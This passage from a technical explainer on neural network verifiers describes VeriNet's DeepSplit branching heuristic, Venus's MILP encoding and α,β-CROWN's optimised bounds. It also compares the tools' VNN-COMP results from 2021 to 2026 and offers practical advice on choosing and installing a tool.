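DeepSplit can also halve the range of a network input. An input has no error of its own, so its score consists entirely of indirect effects. For each later neuron, VeriNet estimates how much of the neuron's input range this halving would remove. Halving $x_1$ in the example would remove a quarter of each neuron's range, giving a score of 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, which is lower than either neuron's score. VeriNet allows input splits only down to a set depth in the tree. Otherwise it could keep halving inputs forever without splitting all the ReLUs, and the completeness proof would fail.

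Input splits are most useful when there are few inputs. *BernBRS* (2026), which describes a verifier for networks with polynomial activation functions, explains that with $d$ inputs of similar influence, each accounts for about $1/d$ of a neuron's range, so halving one input's interval achieves less as $d$ grows. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, while an MNIST network has 784.

#### Linked errors in the LP

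The 2020 version assumed the worst case for each constraint separately, so the LP could place a relaxed neuron on its lower line in one constraint and on its upper line in another. DeepSplit gives each relaxed neuron a variable σ between 0 (lower line) and 1 (upper line) and uses the same σ wherever the neuron's error appears.

Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and a relaxed neuron adds σ both to the input of a split neuron and to the output difference. In the negative branch the LP might contain the constraints

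$$x + \sigma - 0.5 \le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x + \sigma - 0.8 \ge 0.$$

No values of $x$ and σ satisfy both constraints, so the branch is safe. The old version would have set σ to 0 in the first constraint and to 1 in the second. Any $x$ up to 0.5 would then have satisfied both, so VeriNet would have had to keep splitting.

#### Two ways of calculating bounds

DeepSplit also adds reversed SIP (RSIP), the form of back-substitution mentioned earlier. To bound an output from above, RSIP replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. The two lines need not be parallel, so RSIP can use a better lower line than ESIP. The lower line is $z$ if the positive part of the input range is at least as long as the negative part, and zero otherwise.

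RSIP often gives tighter bounds, but it doesn't produce the separate errors used to compute the splitting score. DeepSplit therefore runs RSIP first and then ESIP, and relaxes each neuron using the tighter of the two bounds. The LP receives both sets of output bounds. The first pass uses ESIP alone to save time on easy questions.

### How much each change helped

Henriksen and Lomuscio switched off one component at a time on an MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons.

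| Setting | Cases solved | Time | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 75 | 31.6 s | 8,643 |
| No indirect score | 75 | 429.9 s | 174,040 |
| Old LP encoding | 75 | 184.7 s | 82,966 |
| No RSIP | 72 | 5,568 s | 1,470,569 |

The paper describes the last column as the mean number of branches, but the figures are probably totals. If 8,643 were the mean per case, the program would have handled about 20,000 branches per second.

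RSIP made the largest difference, although it does not choose which neuron to split. Its tighter bounds close branches earlier, so the verifier does not have to explore anything below them. The indirect score cut the time by a factor of 13.6, which is a large effect for a network with only two hidden layers, where the first can influence only the second. The experiment covers only this network, so it does not show how the gains change with depth.

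Henriksen and Lomuscio then compared DeepSplit with the 2020 version of VeriNet and other verifiers that run on ordinary processors, on networks from VNN-COMP 2020, with a limit of 30 minutes per case. DeepSplit was 90 times faster than VeriNet on fully connected networks and 12.3 times faster on convolutional ones.

These ratios compare the total time each tool took on its fastest cases, which are not the same cases for both tools. On the convolutional networks, VeriNet solved 230 cases and DeepSplit solved 282, so the ratio uses each tool's 230 fastest. This leaves out the 52 solved cases that took DeepSplit longest. It also leaves out the time VeriNet spent on cases it never solved, and including that time would have favoured DeepSplit.

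DeepSplit's lead is smaller when measured by the number of cases solved. On the fully connected networks it proved 109 cases safe, and nnenum, the next best verifier, proved 107. On the convolutional networks DeepSplit proved 240 safe, compared with 188 for VeriNet. ERAN, a verifier that builds on DeepPoly, proved 251 safe, though it was among the slowest tools. ERAN found only 3 unsafe cases, while DeepSplit and VeriNet found 42 each, but this comparison is not quite fair because Henriksen and Lomuscio ran ERAN without the attack it had used in the competition.

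### Split selection since DeepSplit

Researchers were still using DeepSplit's rule in 2025. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept it for choosing neurons but changed the order in which the verifier visits branches. The tool prioritizes branches that look likely to contain a counterexample, either because their bounds are far from a proof or because many splits have already removed much of the error. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea further. On one CIFAR-10 network, its greedy version solved 154 of 173 cases, while a verifier that used the same splitting rule but visited branches in first-come, first-served order solved 42.

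A better order mainly helps with unsafe cases, because a proof has to close every branch. The simple verifier also tested only the candidate counterexamples its bound calculation produced. A local search like VeriNet's might have found many of the same counterexamples with little or no branching.

Other work replaces the fixed score with a learned one. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose splits for Marabou, starting from examples produced by existing rules. On the ACAS Xu safety properties, it left 23 questions unsolved after an hour each, while the best fixed rule left 25. The average time fell by about 10%. Training took roughly two hours, so the method is most useful for someone with many questions about the same network.

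A more direct way to judge a split is to try it. α,β-CROWN's standard rule, filtered smart branching, first shortlists neurons using a score that is quick to compute. It then simulates splitting each neuron on the list and calculates the resulting bounds. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the simulation to two successive splits. It does this only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice does the most harm, and then returns to the ordinary rule.

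On questions that needed branching, this made α,β-CROWN 15 to 24% faster on average, and it solved 413 of them instead of 411. The gains in Marabou varied more. On one benchmark of 235 questions, the number solved rose from 30 to 47, but on the MNIST networks it changed little. The simulations also take time, so one easy question went from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, although a hard one fell from 538 seconds to 66. Davis and colleagues did not test DeepSplit's score, which needs no simulation.

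In the example network, simulating one split of each neuron would be enough to show that $h_2$ is the better choice. Splitting $h_1$ leaves a bound of 0.5 in the worse branch, while splitting $h_2$ gives a bound of −0.5 in both branches, which finishes the proof.

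## Choosing between VeriNet, Venus and α,β-CROWN

VeriNet, Venus and α,β-CROWN all use branch and bound and are complete for ReLU networks. They differ mainly in how they calculate bounds within a branch. VeriNet propagates formulas through the network and passes the result to an LP solver. Venus passes the entire network to a solver, and α,β-CROWN can do most of its computation without one.

### Venus: an exact encoding

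Venus also comes from Lomuscio's group at Imperial College. It accepts only ReLU networks, which it encodes as a MILP. For a neuron with input $z$ between $l$ and $u$ and output $h$, the usual encoding adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,\delta, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - \delta).$$

If δ = 0, then $h = 0$ and $z$ cannot be positive, and if δ = 1, then $h = z$ and $z$ cannot be negative, so the encoding is exact. A MILP solver starts by letting δ take fractional values, which turns the problem into an LP. The largest possible $h$ then lies on the same upper line that ESIP uses. The solver recovers the exact network by branching on δ. It has to branch less when $l$ and $u$ are closer to the true limits, so Venus first tightens them with a form of symbolic interval propagation.

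Venus also looks for dependencies between neurons. Suppose the example network had another neuron, $h_3$, with input $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. Whenever $h_1$ is off, $x_1 + x_2$ is at most 0, so $h_3$ must be off too. The constraint $\delta_3 \le \delta_1$ expresses this dependency and rules out one of the four on/off combinations of the two neurons. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021), Venus adds such dependencies to the MILP as extra constraints while the solver is running, and uses them to choose splits that leave fewer whole-number variables in each branch. In the example, splitting on $h_1$ would also fix $h_3$ in the branch where $h_1$ is off.

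### α,β-CROWN: tuned bounds on a GPU

α,β-CROWN substitutes backwards from the output, as RSIP does, but it doesn't fix the lower lines in advance. For a ReLU whose input can be negative or positive, any line $\alpha z$ with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line. α,β-CROWN gives each such neuron its own α and adjusts all of them by gradient ascent, so that the lower bound on $f_c - f_t$ rises. Every value along the way is valid, so it can stop at any time.

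For example, let $z$ lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$f_c - f_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \tfrac{1}{4}z + 0.1.$$

The smallest value is 0.1, so the network is safe. ESIP uses the lower line $z/2$ and gets a bound of −0.15. RSIP uses $z$ and gets −0.65. With a free slope α, the bound is $0.1 - |\alpha - \tfrac{1}{4}|$, and gradient ascent moves α towards 1/4, where the bound is exact. VeriNet would have to split the neuron to prove that the network is safe.

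The β values handle splits. Suppose that in some branch the bound on $f_c - f_t$ is $x + 0.2$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, and that the branch requires $x \ge 0$. VeriNet would give this constraint to its LP solver. α,β-CROWN instead subtracts a multiple of it and minimises

$$x + 0.2 - \beta x, \qquad \beta \ge 0,$$

over the whole range. The subtracted term is never negative inside the branch, so the result is a valid lower bound there for any β. With β = 0, which ignores the constraint, the bound is −0.8. With β = 1 it is 0.2, and the branch is safe. Gradient ascent tunes β together with α.

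For fixed relaxations, the best multipliers give the same bound as an LP. α,β-CROWN can find tighter bounds than a typical LP verifier because it also tunes the slopes used to compute the bounds on hidden neurons. Its calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, so a GPU can bound many branches at once. The developers also use a solver where it helps. In 2021 they needed Gurobi for four benchmarks, mainly to tighten the bounds on individual neurons.

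### VNN-COMP 2021

The first VNN-COMP, in 2020, had no ranking, and participants ran their own tools on their own machines. Lomuscio's group, now called SAIL, entered both Venus and VeriNet and supplied three MNIST networks (SAIL, 2020).

In 2021 the organisers ran all the tools themselves on rented machines that cost about three dollars an hour. Teams could choose a machine with a strong CPU or one with a GPU and a weaker CPU. VeriNet, which by then included DeepSplit, ran without a GPU, as did Venus, while α,β-CROWN used one.

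A correct answer earned 10 points, or only 1 if random tests or a simple attack could find the counterexample. A wrong answer cost 100. The fastest tool on each case got 2 extra points and the second fastest got 1. Times under a second counted as one second, and tools within 0.2 seconds of each other tied. The organisers then expressed each tool's points on a benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points, and added up the percentages for eight benchmarks. (They did not score a ninth.)

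α,β-CROWN won with 779.7, and VeriNet came second with 705.0. Venus came seventh with 189.2, but its team had entered only three benchmarks, so the totals say little about how it compares with the other two. The table covers those three, with the number of cases solved in brackets.

| Benchmark | VeriNet | Venus | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 97.0% (185) | 93.1% (184) | 90.7% (185) |
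| mnistfc | 92.7% (60) | 67.6% (47) | 100% (70) |
| nn4sys | 81.9% (71) | 28.5% (35) | 100% (75) |

On ACAS Xu, VeriNet and α,β-CROWN each solved 185 of the 186 cases. VeriNet scored higher only because of time bonuses. All three tools solved nearly all the cases, even with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

The VeriNet team proposed the mnistfc benchmark, which consists of 90 robustness questions about the three MNIST networks from 2020. VeriNet and α,β-CROWN each found 21 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN proved 49 cases safe and VeriNet 39. The time bonus narrowed the gap in scores because VeriNet was fastest, or tied for fastest, on 57 of the 60 cases it solved. Without bonuses, VeriNet's score would have been 86%. SAIL's *Verinet wins the Second Highest Score Award* (2021) calls VeriNet the best solver in this category, but the final report puts α,β-CROWN first. SAIL published its announcement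 on the day the organisers presented the results, so it may reflect provisional scores.

On nn4sys, a set of networks that look up positions in a database, the speed bonus favored α,β-CROWN instead. It solved only four more cases than VeriNet but was fastest on 73 of the 75 it solved. Venus lost 100 points there for an answer that other tools contradicted. Without that penalty, it would have scored about 40%, still far behind.

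Neither VeriNet nor α,β-CROWN gave an answer that counted as wrong on any benchmark. This is good evidence that neither tool makes errors often, but the check was weak because tools did not yet have to supply counterexamples, and the organisers counted an answer as wrong only if a single tool disagreed with all the others.

### What the scores leave open

Each 2021 score reflects an algorithm, its implementation, the machine it ran on and the team's choice of settings. Comparing tools on machines with equal rental cost makes sense for someone with a fixed budget, but it doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the hardware. α,β-CROWN's lead on mnistfc could come from tuned slopes, the GPU or the Gurobi solver, which its team used on mnistfc and three other benchmarks.

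The OVAL tool from Oxford is a useful comparison because it also relied on the β method and ran on a GPU. It finished behind VeriNet overall, with a score of 581.8. But it had no entry on one scored benchmark and did poorly on another, half of which used a Sigmoid network that OVAL did not support. It scored higher than VeriNet on three of the other six. VeriNet therefore placed second largely because it supported every benchmark.

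The teams also proposed most of the benchmarks and could tune their tools to them. The α,β-CROWN team supplied the residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, and removed all images on which a strong attack succeeded, which left no counterexamples for VeriNet to find. On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 58 of the 72 cases and VeriNet proved 48.

In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers as an ordinary user would, with default settings, on 79 networks from the literature, and found that no single verifier was best on all cases. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) gives the counts for ε = 0.012 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) and a limit of one hour per case. The study did not include Venus.

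| Networks | Cases | VeriNet, one CPU core | α,β-CROWN, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 2,500 | 1,799 | 2,247 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 2,500 | 841 | 1,828 |
| MNIST, Sigmoid | 600 | 581 | 306 |
| MNIST, Tanh | 600 | 556 | 319 |
| CIFAR-10, Sigmoid | 600 | 0 | 538 |
| CIFAR-10, Tanh | 600 | 0 | 497 |

On Sigmoid and Tanh networks for MNIST, VeriNet solved far more cases on one CPU core than α,β-CROWN did on a GPU. It solved none on Sigmoid and Tanh networks for CIFAR-10, with a 3 GB memory limit that did not apply to the GPU tools. König ran VeriNet through a common interface that contained an older version, so the table probably understates what the 2021 version could do.

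Running times on one core and on a whole GPU are hard to compare fairly, because a machine with 32 cores can run 32 copies of VeriNet on different questions at once, while α,β-CROWN uses the whole GPU for each question. Someone with thousands of moderately easy questions may care more about how many are solved per dollar than about how long each one takes.

König's results also suggest running more than one tool. On the CIFAR-10 ReLU networks, Neurify solved 915 cases, more than VeriNet, which was meant to improve on it. Running both tools for half the time each would have solved 963. BaDNB, the GPU verifier in the OVAL framework, solved 2,332 cases on these networks, more than α,β-CROWN.

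### VeriNet in 2022 and the field in 2026

VeriNet's team entered again in 2022, this time on a machine with a GPU. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) list it third, with 892.4 points, in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*. α,β-CROWN won with 1,274.9, and MN-BaB, from ETH Zurich, came second with 1,017.5. VeriNet's score fell from 90% of the winner's in 2021 to 70% in 2022.

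The gap came from safety proofs, as VeriNet proved only 526 cases safe while α,β-CROWN proved 723. VeriNet found 228 counterexamples, one more than either of the tools ranked above it. It again had no incorrect results, and this time the organisers could check this better because tools had to supply their counterexamples. Venus did not take part.

In 2022, the VeriNet team also proposed a benchmark for bias fields, which are smooth changes in brightness across an image. The original VeriNet program could only let each pixel vary independently. To get around this, the team added layers in front of the network for each image that compute the altered image from 16 parameters, so the verifier needs only a range for each parameter. Any tool that accepts the combined network can check such changes.

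Neither VeriNet nor Venus was among the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 points in the main track, according to Ladner and colleagues. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came second with 2,278.6. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines known methods, including MILP solving and α-style tuning of slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs. The competition no longer gives time bonuses, so the small gap in points reflects the number of cases solved. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases, and Vibecheck solved 3,108.

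The one remaining link to Venus is Bright, which came seventh. Elena Botoeva, who co-wrote the first paper on Venus's dependency method and is now at the University of Kent, co-develops it. Like α,β-CROWN, Bright propagates bounds on a GPU, but it can also pass some branches to a MILP solver.

The 2026 results also include a very simple tool, SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then tries bound propagation with tuned slopes, without any splitting. It solved 1,551 cases, nearly half of the total. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. Fourteen of its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. For a user who mainly wants to find failures, the choice of a complete verifier may matter less than the rankings suggest.

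### Getting and running VeriNet

VeriNet has become harder to recommend for new projects. In September 2025, a page from the VAS group (SAIL's former name) still listed both Venus and VeriNet among the open-source packages the group was actively maintaining. As of December 2026, SAIL's *Software* page lists Venus but not VeriNet. SAIL gives no reason for the omission, which doesn't by itself prove that the group has abandoned VeriNet.

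The version of VeriNet behind its latest results, from the 2022 competition, is also not public, according to Müller and colleagues. They link to the group's GitHub repository but note that it holds an old version, so nobody outside the group can use it to reproduce the 2022 scores.

The VAS group also has a GitHub repository called VeriNet-OpenSource, whose name makes it easy to mistake for the one to download. Its README warns that this version is outdated and unsuitable for benchmarking, and refers users to the main repository.

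The 2020 version of VeriNet uses Gurobi, which is free for academic users. By 2021 Henriksen and Lomuscio had switched to Xpress, another commercial solver, which requires a paid or academic licence for large networks. Venus also uses Gurobi, and α,β-CROWN needs it only for certain benchmarks.

The simplest way to install VeriNet may be auto-verify, a package that sets up several verifiers and gives them a common interface. According to ADA Research's *Auto-Verify*, a single command installs VeriNet, nnenum, α,β-CROWN or OVAL, depending on the name given. The developers have tested the package only on Linux. ADA Research's *How to guides* explain how to call these verifiers from VERONA, the group's software for robustness experiments.

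Debona, a fork of the 2020 version of VeriNet by Brix and Noll of RWTH Aachen University, allows the upper and lower lines to have different slopes. The 2022 version runs ESIP first and uses the more computationally intensive RSIP only if that fails, much as DeepSplit does. Debona came sixth in 2021, ahead of Venus, although other tools contradicted 14 of its answers. In 2022 it came eighth with no incorrect results. Its repository describes support for fully connected layers only, so it cannot replace VeriNet on convolutional networks.

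### Which tool for which job

For a new project with access to a GPU, α,β-CROWN is the best starting point. It has the strongest competition record, its developers are still working on it, and it accepts many kinds of network, including transformers. It has many settings, and with the defaults it was less dominant in König's results than in competitions, so users with hard verification problems should expect to spend time tuning it.

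VeriNet is worth trying on small Sigmoid or Tanh networks when only CPUs are available. Its advantage in König's tests was clearest in that setting, and auto-verify makes it easy to try. It is also a useful baseline for research on splitting rules. Anyone who publishes a comparison with VeriNet should state which version they ran.

Venus suits ReLU networks small enough for a MILP to be manageable, such as those of ACAS Xu, but it requires a Gurobi licence. Its results on mnistfc suggest that it falls behind quickly as networks grow. It can also be used to check a "safe" answer from α,β-CROWN. Both programs propagate bounds, but Venus relies on a MILP solver for the final decision, so a bug in one is less likely to appear in the other.
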